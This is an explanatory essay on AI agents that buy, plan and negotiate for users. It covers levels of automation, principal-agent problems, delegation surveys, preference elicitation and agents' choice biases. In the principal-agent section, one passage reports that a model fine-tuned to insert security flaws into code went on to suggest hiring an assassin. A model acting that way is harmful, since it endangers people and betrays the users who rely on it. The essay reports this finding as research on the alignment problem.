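# AI agents that decide, forecast and negotiate for people, and what this does to human agency

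## What it means to let software act for a person

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending offers or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. Since 2025, technology companies have offered agents that shop, book travel, write emails and haggle for their users. For example, a woman whose bicycle has broken beyond repair might type into her phone, "Replace my bicycle for under $100."

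She delegates a good deal of work with that sentence. She has stated her aim only roughly. She hasn't given her height, or said whether a second-hand bicycle will do or whether the $100 includes delivery, so the agent must ask her or guess. Then it searches shops and classified ads. It also has to predict whether the $60 bicycle with the rusty chain will last the winter, and whether a seller who asks $120 would take $95. It chooses a bicycle, writes to the seller and bargains over the price. Finally, it pays with her money, which is often the hardest step to undo.

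She doesn't have to hand over all of this. She could let the agent search and forecast, then do the rest herself, or pick the bicycle herself and leave only the haggling to the agent. Surveys on whether people want AI agents get very different results, and much of the variation probably comes from which of these steps the questions refer to.

### Mandates, advisers and delegates

The user is the person or firm the agent acts for; economists and lawyers use the older word "principal". Delegation means giving the agent the power to settle a matter, so that its choice stands unless someone intervenes. The mandate is the goal, instructions and limits within which the agent may act. In the bicycle case, the goal is something she can ride, and the only stated limit is the $100. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study in which 20 university students ran errands with the open-source agent OpenClaw,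 likens the mandate to a program the user writes to set which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and with how much autonomy. Some shops offer preset limits. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

An adviser recommends a move and leaves the decision to the person, while a delegate decides and acts for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) add a coach, which criticises a move the person has drafted before they make it. In their study, 243 people tried all three in a bargaining game. The adviser was the favourite of 44% and the delegate of 19%, although groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate.

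Engineers drew finer distinctions long before language models. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked at MIT on remote-controlled undersea machines, published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. In the wording that later became standard, slightly shortened, it runs:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
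4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

At level 4 the agent is an adviser. It recommends one bicycle to the cyclist, with a link and some reasons, and she decides whether to buy it. At level 5 the agent has already agreed on $90 with the seller and filled in her address, and it waits for her to tap "yes". At level 7 it pays and then sends her the receipt, which makes it a full delegate.

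Products on sale in 2026 operate at several of these levels. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September, works at level 5 for purchases, because Meta (2026) promises that it checks with the user before it buys anything or sends an email. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails and plan* reports that Muse completes "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, which puts those tasks at level 7 or higher. Amazon's shopping assistant falls between levels 6 and 7. A customer can set a price at which it buys an item automatically, and then has 24 hours to cancel the order, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*.

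A single number for a whole agent can mislead, though. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers rate the gathering of information, its analysis, the decision and the action separately. Muse, for example, is high on the scale for searching, whatever happens at checkout. For *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a partner that helps companies sell to agents ran thousands of shopping requests through Muse and three rival agents. Muse nearly always began in Meta's own product catalogue and pulled at most 50 options. When it also opened a browser, it looked at three product pages on average. The user has the final say on the purchase, but she doesn't see how Muse made the shortlist.

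### The principal-agent problem

People have long had trouble getting others to act in their interests, and economists have modelled this formally since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem. One cause is that the two parties want different things. An estate agent on a 3% commission earns only $300 more by getting another $10,000 from a buyer, so she has reason to recommend a quick sale. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson tested this in 2008 by comparing the houses that American estate agents sold for clients with the houses they sold for themselves. The agents' own houses stayed on the market about ten days longer and sold for nearly 4% more.

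Differing aims do harm mainly because the agent usually knows more than the principal. The house seller cannot tell how hard her agent worked or what the buyer hinted over the phone. The cyclist sees the bicycle that arrives but not the better one the agent skipped.

Even a diligent agent with no interests of its own goes wrong if its instructions leave out something that matters, and all instructions do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compare this to the incompleteness of contracts, since nobody can list her preferences over every product she might be offered, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality. If bicycles differ in ten respects, with five possibilities for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and the buyer has mentioned only the price.

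People also hold preferences they might not think to mention. *From Prompt to Purchase*, a survey of 2,191 US consumers by the payments trade publisher PYMNTS, asked respondents to imagine an AI assistant buying an identical item from one of three types of seller, with the same price, shipping and returns. Only 21.8% were happy to let the assistant choose. The rest cared which type of seller it used, even though the sellers were the same in most of the ways that ordinarily matter to shoppers.

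People have traditionally guarded against an agent's failures by paying for results, checking the work, relying on reputation and suing. Some of these remedies suit software better than others, because software reduces some parts of the problem and changes others. Hadfield and Koh point out that a human agent dislikes work and may shirk, whereas a developer can in principle design a program's rewards so that it does not.

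Software is cheap enough that people can delegate errands that were never worth hiring someone for. Nobody hires a person at $30 an hour to save $15 on a used bicycle, but a program can write to forty sellers for very little. The main expense is now the user's own time, and the time spent checking the agent's work can easily be worth more than the agent cost to run.

Software can also be copied. If ten thousand cyclists hire ten thousand human buyers, the buyers will mostly make different mistakes. Ten thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, though an improvement to one copy can also go to all of them at once. Agents from different makers already make many of the same choices. In tests by Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in advising sellers, a product that one agent picked had a 73% chance of being picked by at least one of the other three. The agents' choices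 were therefore far from independent, but this doesn't prove that they shared an error, since they may have agreed because one product was the best buy.

Human and AI agents differ most deeply in where their goals come from. A human agent has interests that the principal can roughly guess, such as earning money and avoiding effort. An AI agent's behaviour is shaped in stages. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjusts it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters score highly. The developer then adds standing instructions that users generally don't see. The user's own instruction, the sentence about the bicycle, comes last. When that instruction leaves something open, training strongly influences what the agent does, and neither the user nor the developer has a simple way to know in advance what that will be. Getting a system to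 pursue the goals people intend for it is what researchers call the alignment problem.

It is hard to say how worrying this is for ordinary errands. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much like the consistent, self-interested actors of economics textbooks, which would make them fairly predictable. But they also cite work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. In their most striking example, researchers further trained a model on the narrow task of slipping security flaws into code. The model then suggested a hired assassin to a user who complained about a spouse, which nobody had trained it to do. A bicycle errand is very different, but the example is a reason not to assume that an agent that behaves well on tested tasks has the goal its maker intended.

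### From proxy bids to language-model agents

Software has acted for people in narrow matters for about three decades. Proxy bidding on eBay and other auction sites is a clear example. A bidder enters the most she would pay, and the program raises her bid in small steps, only as high as needed. If her limit for a bicycle is $100 and the next-highest limit is $70, she gets it for a little over $70. Her instruction is a single number, which leaves nothing to interpret. She also has little reason to enter less than she would really pay, because the price depends on her rival's limit and not on her own.

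Researchers in the 1990s tried to delegate more to software. BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting put online in 1995, compared prices for music CDs across web shops, and several of the shops soon blocked it. At the MIT Media Lab, Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes built Kasbah, a marketplace in which users created buying and selling agents. A seller gave her agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, and one of three curves that set how the price would fall from the first to the second. The agents then haggled with each other. Users did delegate the bargaining, but an agent's whole strategy was the curve its user had picked.

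Finance went furthest in letting software act for people, because its goods are standardised and speed is profitable. Brokers' programs split large orders into small ones to avoid moving the price, and other programs trade in fractions of a second on rules that people set beforehand. The danger became clear in August 2012, when faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the people supervising the software were too slow to prevent it.

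All of these programs were given their mandates as numbers and worked in settings prepared for them. Agents built on language models can be given a mandate in ordinary sentences and can act on websites designed for humans. Hadfield and Koh recount that in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and in May the programming agent Codex. OpenClaw followed late that year and spread quickly among programmers. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described Muse as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and noted that agents were not yet widely used.

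Clicking through web pages is slow and breaks easily, so companies have also written protocols, shared formats that let an agent deal with other software directly. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools. A service sends the agent a list of the things it can do and the inputs each one needs. The model writes a request in that format, the agent's software passes it on, and the result comes back as text. Google's Agent2Agent protocol of 2025 covers messages between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, and others can then send it tasks and receive progress reports and results. For payments, the shop and the bank also want proof that a person authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, provides digitally signed records of what the user asked for and what she approved, so that a third party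 can later compare the two. Muse uses a simpler method, in which the payment company Stripe generates a card number that works once, so the shop never sees the real one.

### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

By autumn 2026, shoppers in the United States could choose among several agents. Muse can browse, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A second program, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Andreessen Horowitz tested Muse alongside its rivals Grok Bot, Instinct and Dots. OpenAI has added a wallet to ChatGPT that lets it pay at retailers' checkouts, and Google has begun to extend its agent checkout to Canada, as Digiday reports. Some large retailers, including Amazon, block outside agents.

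How people use these agents is much less clear than how they could use them. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates four layers, each inside the one before: what AI can do, what someone has made available, what workers use, and what they actually commit to it. Most of the consumer numbers come from opinion surveys, which record what people think they would allow rather than any of these four layers.

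PYMNTS reported that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own. The summary containing the 6% figure gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so the figure is weak evidence on its own. The same summary says that 12% of merchants are truly ready for agents. Judging by the findings reported alongside it, that figure seems to come from the survey of 60 executives behind PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*. If so, it represents about seven people.

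Still, surveys with a known sample give results close to the 6% when the question is similarly strict. In January 2026 Gartner, a research firm that advises marketers, asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make the purchase decision. No more than 11% would, even for household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow the choice of household supplies, as IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports. The marketing company Zeta asked 2,000 adults who already shop with AI about buying holiday gifts within a budget. According to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, 9% would let AI buy gifts without reviewing each one themselves, and 50% would if they approved each purchase first.

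More people say they would let an agent buy for them when the question is softer. Digiday reports that Okta, which sells identity software, found that 31% were likely to let an agent complete a purchase unreviewed. In a survey of 2,000 Americans by Visa and the pollster Morning Consult, 38% were "comfortable" with an autonomous purchase, yet 60% would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval, according to The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*. The outlier is a survey of more than 2,000 consumers for the advertising agency Croud, in which 69% would let AI buy something without approving that transaction. That figure would include someone willing to let AI buy only washing powder. Croud gave neither detailed dates nor a margin of error, according to ConsumerAffairs.

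Nearly all of these firms sell services to companies that hope to profit from shopping agents, and they all asked slightly different questions. A cautious reading is that somewhere between one in ten and two in five Americans would generally let an agent buy unsupervised, and that more would do so for cheap goods they buy regularly. The evidence is much stronger that fewer people would let an agent commit to a purchase than search for one, and a similar gap appears outside shopping. In PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit*, a survey of 2,304 consumers, 63% would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it submit an application, even if they had final approval.

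Familiarity may reduce this reluctance, but the evidence is mixed. Among early adopters in the Okta survey, 62% would let an agent make purchases unchecked, though people who trust software are also the ones who adopt it early. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt*, which draws on 31,447 responses, reports that the share of Americans interested in letting AI manage their money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% a year later.

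In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses in nine areas of life. People tended to be more willing to automate a task if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected savings. Many described, in their own words, a kind of bounded autonomy in which the agent does most of the work and a person keeps oversight or the final say. The reactions of the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?*, who were given a working agent, were consistent with this. They often tolerated mediocre output, but not unauthorised action on anything irreversible or visible to other people.

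Hard data on behaviour are scarce, and some of the published figures are doubtful. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) cites the security company HUMAN's finding that Muse makes up 72% of daily AI-agent requests on average, and that 84% of Muse's requests go to product and search pages. These are shares of the traffic that one vendor sees, with no total given, and one purchase takes many page views, so they don't measure how often people buy. Digiday gives an eMarketer forecast that US sales completed entirely through agents will be $1.44 billion in 2026, grow by about 11% a year and reach "$2.17 trillion" by 2030. These figures contain an error, and it is safer not to use them. A channel this new would hardly grow at only 11% a year, and the figures look like those for all US online retail in trillions of dollars, which the Census Bureau put at about $1.19 trillion for 2024.

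At work, delegation has probably gone further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyses usage data from Codex and finds that people delegate documents, data analysis and message coordination to it as well as coding. However, its most detailed data cover OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits and are very different from a typical workforce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 69 agents in operation at organisations across 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. Of these, 92.5% served human users, more often the organisation's own employees than its customers, and the rest served other software. Agents that deal mainly with other agents were therefore rare in that sample, but firms seem open to using them. In the Visa survey, 53% of 512 business decision-makers said they would let an AI agent negotiate prices or terms directly with another one.

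## How an agent learns what its user wants

An agent needs some idea of what a person wants before it can search or bargain well for her. Researchers call finding this out preference elicitation. The agent can read her instructions, look through her past purchases, learn from her corrections to its work, or interview her. Products often combine several of these methods, each of which misses some of what she wants.

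### Why instructions are always incomplete

Gillian Hadfield first developed the comparison between instructions and contracts with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They stressed that contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill most of them. When an American shop sells a bicycle, the law generally implies a promise that it is fit to ride, even if nobody says so. Similarly, if the cyclist sends a friend out with $100 to buy one, she doesn't have to tell him to avoid a bicycle with a cut lock hanging from its frame.

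A language model has learned many of these customs from its training text, and it would probably avoid the cut lock too. But custom doesn't determine the saddle height or the brand, so the agent has to guess, and it will often choose whatever suits a typical customer or whatever the shop lists first. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a small test by the advertising agency Dentsu, in which Muse had to buy toys, running gear and kitchen appliances under a price cap. In eight of the ten cases where the instructions named no brand, Muse considered only one. Many human shoppers also consider only one brand, but they know that they have done so.

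Hadfield and Koh point out that when an agent guesses wrong about what its user wants, she ends up with a worse set of goods at the same prices, just as if she had made the mistake herself. If many agents err in the same direction, prices can stop reflecting what people want. The agent could ask instead of guessing, but each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

### What a written description gives away

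Users can help an agent learn what they want by telling it more. "Buy me headphones" leaves nearly everything open, but a graduate student who says she needs them for the bus and the library, and would rather not spend much, rules out a good part of the market.

A user who describes herself to a shopping agent may also be telling the seller what she can pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested this in 720 conversations between two language models, one shopping for wireless headphones and the other acting as the seller. Some of the buyer's agents received a description of the buyer without a dollar figure, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. Others received a budget, such as $200, and strict orders to keep it secret. A third model then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's reservation price, here the most she would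 pay. The true reservation prices ranged from $50 to $500.

Agents that were given a secret budget revealed little about it. When one buyer's limit was $100 higher than another's, the estimate rose by only $21 on average. When agents were given a personal description of the buyer and no budget figure, it rose by $100. The average error was also smaller, at $48 compared with $92 for the secret budgets. Deleting every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations reduced the $100 rise only to $93. The agent revealed the buyer's limit mostly through how it shopped, such as which features it asked about and whether it treated a $40 difference as important.

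All the parties here were software, and the researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels. Real people's descriptions would probably reveal less, since a well-paid consultant may want cheap headphones. Still, Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to be discreet can't solve the problem, because the agent leaks the information by representing its user faithfully. They suggest, among other things, an intermediary that hides which buyer is behind a request, though this would make the results somewhat less personalized. Giving the agent only a budget is safer, but then it wouldn't know whether the user needs noise cancellation.

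### Past behaviour and corrections

An agent can learn what its user wants from the user's past behaviour, so the user doesn't have to write it down. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that people reveal their preferences by what they choose. Online shops have long used a version of this idea called collaborative filtering, in which a program finds customers with similar histories and recommends what they liked.

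A purchase record shows what someone chose but not why. The cyclist's last order may have been a child's bicycle for her nephew. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses. Clicks depend on what the site happened to display, and new customers have no history. Ratings of single items also give little information about sets of items, since someone who loves thrillers may not want five of them for one holiday.

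Cruz and colleagues used six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads to test whether people's own words are a better guide to what they want than records of their behaviour. They gave GPT-5 item descriptions and each user's past reviews, without training it for the task, and compared its recommendations with those of carefully tuned collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering needed about a million recorded interactions across all users to match GPT-5, with a range of 300,000 to a million on Goodreads and 800,000 to ten million on Amazon. Their explanation is that reviews mention characteristics that many items share. A shop can apply a customer's complaint about a narrow saddle to hundreds of bicycles, but it can learn about only one bicycle from a return. Combining the reviews with the interaction data worked better than using either alone.

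This is good evidence that text is a rich source, but it comes from people who write reviews, and many shoppers don't. The test also measures how well a system predicts choices, and people don't always choose what they would like to have chosen. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman reported in 2009 that customers of an Australian DVD rental service kept documentaries longer than action films. An agent that learned from what these customers ordered would send more documentaries and fewer action films than one that learned from what they promptly watched, and it isn't obvious which agent would serve them better.

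Corrections help with things that people recognise but can't specify. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips and asking which looked more like one. The robot learned from about 900 answers, without anyone having to define a backflip. Developers later used the same method to train language models.

Few users will correct a shopping agent 900 times, and each correction carries little information. If the cyclist rejects a red bicycle with thin tyres at $90, the agent can't tell whether she minded the colour, the tyres or the price. Ten books can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so an agent that could only ask which of two books she preferred might need at least 22 answers to learn her ranking. She also corrects only what she notices, so she won't object if the agent skips a better bicycle that she never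 saw. A purchase is also harder to correct than a draft email, because she may have to return the item.

### Project Swap

An interview can reveal more than a correction, because the user can give her reasons. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's experimental marketplace for employees' belongings, the company's AI model Claude interviewed each participant, and the answers went into the standing instructions for that person's agent. But an interview about what people want to buy may not reveal what they already own. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one they already had, according to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*.

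The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent can learn about its user's reading tastes from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each then sent a Claude-based agent to an open trading floor to negotiate trades with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents' rankings.

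The agent's and user's rankings of the ten books agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with an average of 22.5 from guessing. The rank correlation is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, or 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

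That is only a weak match with a person's taste. For any one participant, a random ordering would get 27 or more pairs right about a quarter of the time, though an average across six offices is much less likely to be luck. If the agent chose the book at the top of its own list and its errors followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that its choice was, on average, its user's fourth favourite of the ten. A random choice would average between fifth and sixth.

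A perfect score was probably impossible, because people were ranking books they may not have read, and many would have ranked them somewhat differently a week later.

The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what they didn't know about their users and less to how they traded. This makes sense, since an agent that wrongly believes its user loves crime novels can negotiate skilfully and still get a book the user doesn't want.

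Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This finding is about bargaining, so better information about people's tastes might still have helped. The experiment's conditions were also favourable, because Anthropic's employees are presumably more practised than most people at explaining themselves to Claude, and a disappointing free book does little harm.

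### Liang's AI clones

An agent that knows only roughly what its user wants still has one large advantage over her, because it can consider thousands of options while she considers a few. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, the economist Annie Liang (2025) asks whether this advantage makes up for the agent's imprecise knowledge. Her main example is dating, but she applies the same model to hiring, finding a therapist and buying a home.

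In this model, each person is a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each trait, such as punctuality or sense of humour. Everyone else lies at random inside a ball of radius 1 centred on the user, and the further away someone is, the worse the match. She can meet *m* people in person and pick the closest. Alternatively, a platform makes an "AI clone" of everybody, including her, by adding a random error to every trait of the person's true point. It then matches her with the person whose clone is closest to her own. Her happiness with the match depends on how close she is to the real person.

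For a single trait, the closest of the *m* people she meets is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, so 1/2 for one meeting and 1/3 for two. A platform with an unlimited pool and errors of typical size 0.05 can always find a clone identical to hers. But errors can make two different people's clones identical, and the person behind the matching clone is still about 0.056 away on average. Adding candidates can't reduce this distance. Seventeen meetings do slightly better, with an average of 1/18, or just under 0.056. Liang proves that for any number of traits, some finite number of meetings beats the platform, however large its pool.

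Liang's more striking theorem is that, with enough traits, meeting two people and choosing the better match gives a better result on average than using the platform. If *k* is the number of traits and the greatest possible distance from the centre is 1, the chance that a random person lies within distance *r* of the centre is *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. With one trait, half of all people are within a distance of 0.5. With ten traits it is one person in 1,024, and with 150 it is practically nobody. Almost everyone is then nearly as far away as possible, and the clones' errors obscure the small differences between candidates. A random stranger is on average *k*/(*k* + 1) away, and choosing the better of two people reduces this distance by roughly 1/(2*k*). The platform's improvement over a random stranger shrinks faster than that as traits are added. In Liang's simulation with 10,000 candidates, two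 meetings overtook the platform at about 150 traits.

At 150 traits, the formulas put a random stranger at a distance of 0.993 and the better of two strangers at 0.990, so the user has beaten the platform but still has a poor match. Even a platform that made no errors would only find her a match at about 0.94 among 10,000 candidates.

The result also depends on how the errors scale with the number of traits. The ball keeps the same radius however many traits there are, so people differ less on each trait as more are added. The typical spread on a trait is 0.58 when there is one trait and 0.08 when there are 150, but the error on each trait stays the same size. An error of 0.05 is therefore less than a tenth of the spread in the first case and more than half of it in the second. If the errors shrank in proportion to the spread, an unlimited pool would easily beat two meetings. Liang shows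 that, for any fixed number of traits, the best match becomes perfect as the errors vanish, so more accurate clones keep helping, while more candidates help only up to a limit.

Liang also assumes that people judge everyone they meet without error. In practice, people may misjudge someone after a promising first date, and if two meetings reveal only some of the 150 traits, meeting in person loses much of its advantage. Her result also requires that many traits matter and that they can't be predicted from a few. She cites studies of romantic matching which suggest that compatibility meets this requirement. The choice of a bicycle depends mostly on size, condition, gears and price, so the model is a better reason to meet a prospective flatmate than to visit two bicycle sellers.

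One compromise is for the platform to draw up a shortlist and the user to meet the people on it. Liang expects this to help little when people have very many traits, because the shortlist would be close to a random sample. She conjectures that meeting one extra stranger would help more. By the same reasoning, the shortlist should be the better option for goods with only a few important features.

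In an extension of the model, the platform has plenty of data on some people and little on others, although both groups are equally compatible with the user. It matches her with someone from the well-documented group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many traits. Clones built from less data have larger errors, and when there are many traits, such a clone rarely resembles the user's by chance. An agent that compares products would presumably favour detailed listings over sparse ones for the same reason.

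### Preferences that people form by choosing

In Liang's model, the user has a fixed position at the centre of the ball, and the clone is a poor copy of it. For many choices, the user may have no such definite preference to copy. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, about $24 against $20, but people who saw both offered more for the torn one, $27 against $19. Few people can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

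If an agent had asked these people what they would pay for a music dictionary, they would have answered honestly, but their answers would have changed as soon as they saw the alternative. Delegating a search can therefore keep people from discovering what they want. Someone who looks at a dozen bicycles herself may learn that she cares about weight, but if an agent does the looking, she may never find out. Agents are also harder to score in such cases, because the user has no settled preference for them to match.

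Agents can ask much better questions than shops do. A typical shop offers filters for price, size and colour. An agent can ask a cyclist how far she rides and whether she has somewhere dry to keep the bicycle, and each answer affects the choice of several features at once. In principle, 24 yes-or-no questions could single out one bicycle from the nearly ten million combinations of ten features, if each question halved the remaining options and she could answer them all.

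Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had a language model interview people about preferences such as which articles they would like to read, then checked how well a model given the transcript predicted their answers to new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so a good interview can partly replace browsing. But as with Hsee's dictionaries, an agent that chooses which two products to show side by side can change which one its user prefers.

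## How agents choose and plan, and where their choices go wrong

Even an agent that knows its user's tastes well still has to turn them into actions. Buying a bicycle takes only a few actions, but planning a trip can take dozens that depend on each other. For example, the flight sets the dates of the hotel stay, and the fare determines how much is left to spend on the hotel.

### The planning loop

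Suppose a man in New York tells an agent, "Get me to Lisbon, leaving Thursday and back on Tuesday, flights and hotel under $1,500." Most agents built on language models handle such a request in a loop, which researchers at Princeton and Google popularised in 2022 under the name ReAct. The model writes a note about what to do next, requests an action and reads the result before it writes the next note. For the trip, the loop might run like this:

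1. Read the mandate. The city, the days and the $1,500 are fixed. The agent has to guess whether he minds a stopover.
2. Plan. The agent decides to price the flights first and spend what remains on the hotel.
3. Call a tool. It sends the airports and dates to a flight search, in the format the search requires.
4. Read the result. The cheapest direct flights cost $820 return. They leave on Thursday evening and land on Friday morning, so he needs four nights. Central hotels charge $190 a night, or $760, which brings the total to $1,580.
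5. Revise. The agent searches again and finds flights with a stop for $700, so the total falls to $1,460.
6. Commit. It books the hotel, which he can cancel, before the flights, which he can't.

The middle steps may repeat many times. At each turn, the software typically gives the model the record of what it has read and written so far, so a mistake in that record can affect every later step.

### How an early error carries forward

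If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time.

Real errors aren't independent, though. Suppose the agent misses that the flight lands on Friday and searches for a hotel from Thursday. It then plans for five nights, which would cost $950 at a central hotel and break the budget. So it moves him to a $150 hotel by the airport, where his room sits empty the first night. Each later step is sensible given the wrong date, and the total of $1,450 looks fine.

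This makes the 55% figure unreliable in both directions. If an agent misreads the date on 4% of trips and then gets half of the steps on those trips wrong, it gets 98% of all steps right and 96% of its trips go perfectly. The failures are rarer than the formula predicts, but much worse. Some errors also do no harm, because a tool returns an error message and the agent tries again.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much an agent's starting point affects its later steps. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question to answer by searching them. In one experiment, the first page of results always contained the same three documents, but the researchers varied whether the one supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the misleading document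 first made agents more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 26 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents received all the evidence at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

When Opus 5 saw the misleading document first, it usually didn't open the correct one. In the 58 trials where it did, it never adopted the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the correct document but still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. A reminder to check the other side might therefore help Opus 5 but do little for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of Xiao and Yu's trials of such instructions, agents opened more of the opposing evidence but became less accurate.

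Agents can also persist with a failing approach. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten fruitless steps and others a neutral record of the same length. The fruitless record made agents less likely to change strategy, by 15 points for Opus 5 and 63.5 points for the open model Qwen3-Next. These were artificial puzzles, and the result-order test allowed only three searches or document openings, so the numbers probably don't carry over to travel booking. But the experiments are good evidence that one bad step makes others more likely, even in recent models.

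### What makes an agent pick a product

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how agents make a single choice. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products of one type, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. An agent received a screenshot and had to choose something that would suit a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attaching labels at random. This let them separate the effect of each feature from the quality of the product.

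The analysis used a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score and makes its chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to that score. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by *e*<sup>1.06</sup>, or about 2.9. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the badge raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the same analysis, a seller who received the badge could have raised the price by 92% without making Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to choose the product. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances with all three AI models tested.

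All three agents also preferred the top row, but favoured different columns. If the eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would pick each one 12.5% of the time, but the fitted scores imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row, where a product sold about five times as often as in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and position still affected their choices when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data.

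Favouring a position does no harm when products are identical, so Allouah and colleagues tested whether agents miss real differences by making one of eight otherwise identical products slightly better. When its rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another product in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Both did better when the gap was larger. The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, so a user can avoid some of these mistakes by stating what matters.

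The choice of agent also affects which products people get. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A user who gave the same instructions before and after the update would have received different products.

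### Taking the first acceptable offer

In many markets, an agent must ask sellers for offers and decide when to stop looking. Microsoft researchers simulated this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. In one version, each customer's agent had to find a Mexican restaurant with particular dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. It could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay. A meal was worth nothing to the customer if it failed to meet any one of the requirements. Otherwise, it was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and the customer gained that amount minus the price paid.

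When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But more search results led to worse choices. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. These results weaken one of the main hopes for delegation, that software will compare options a person has no time for.

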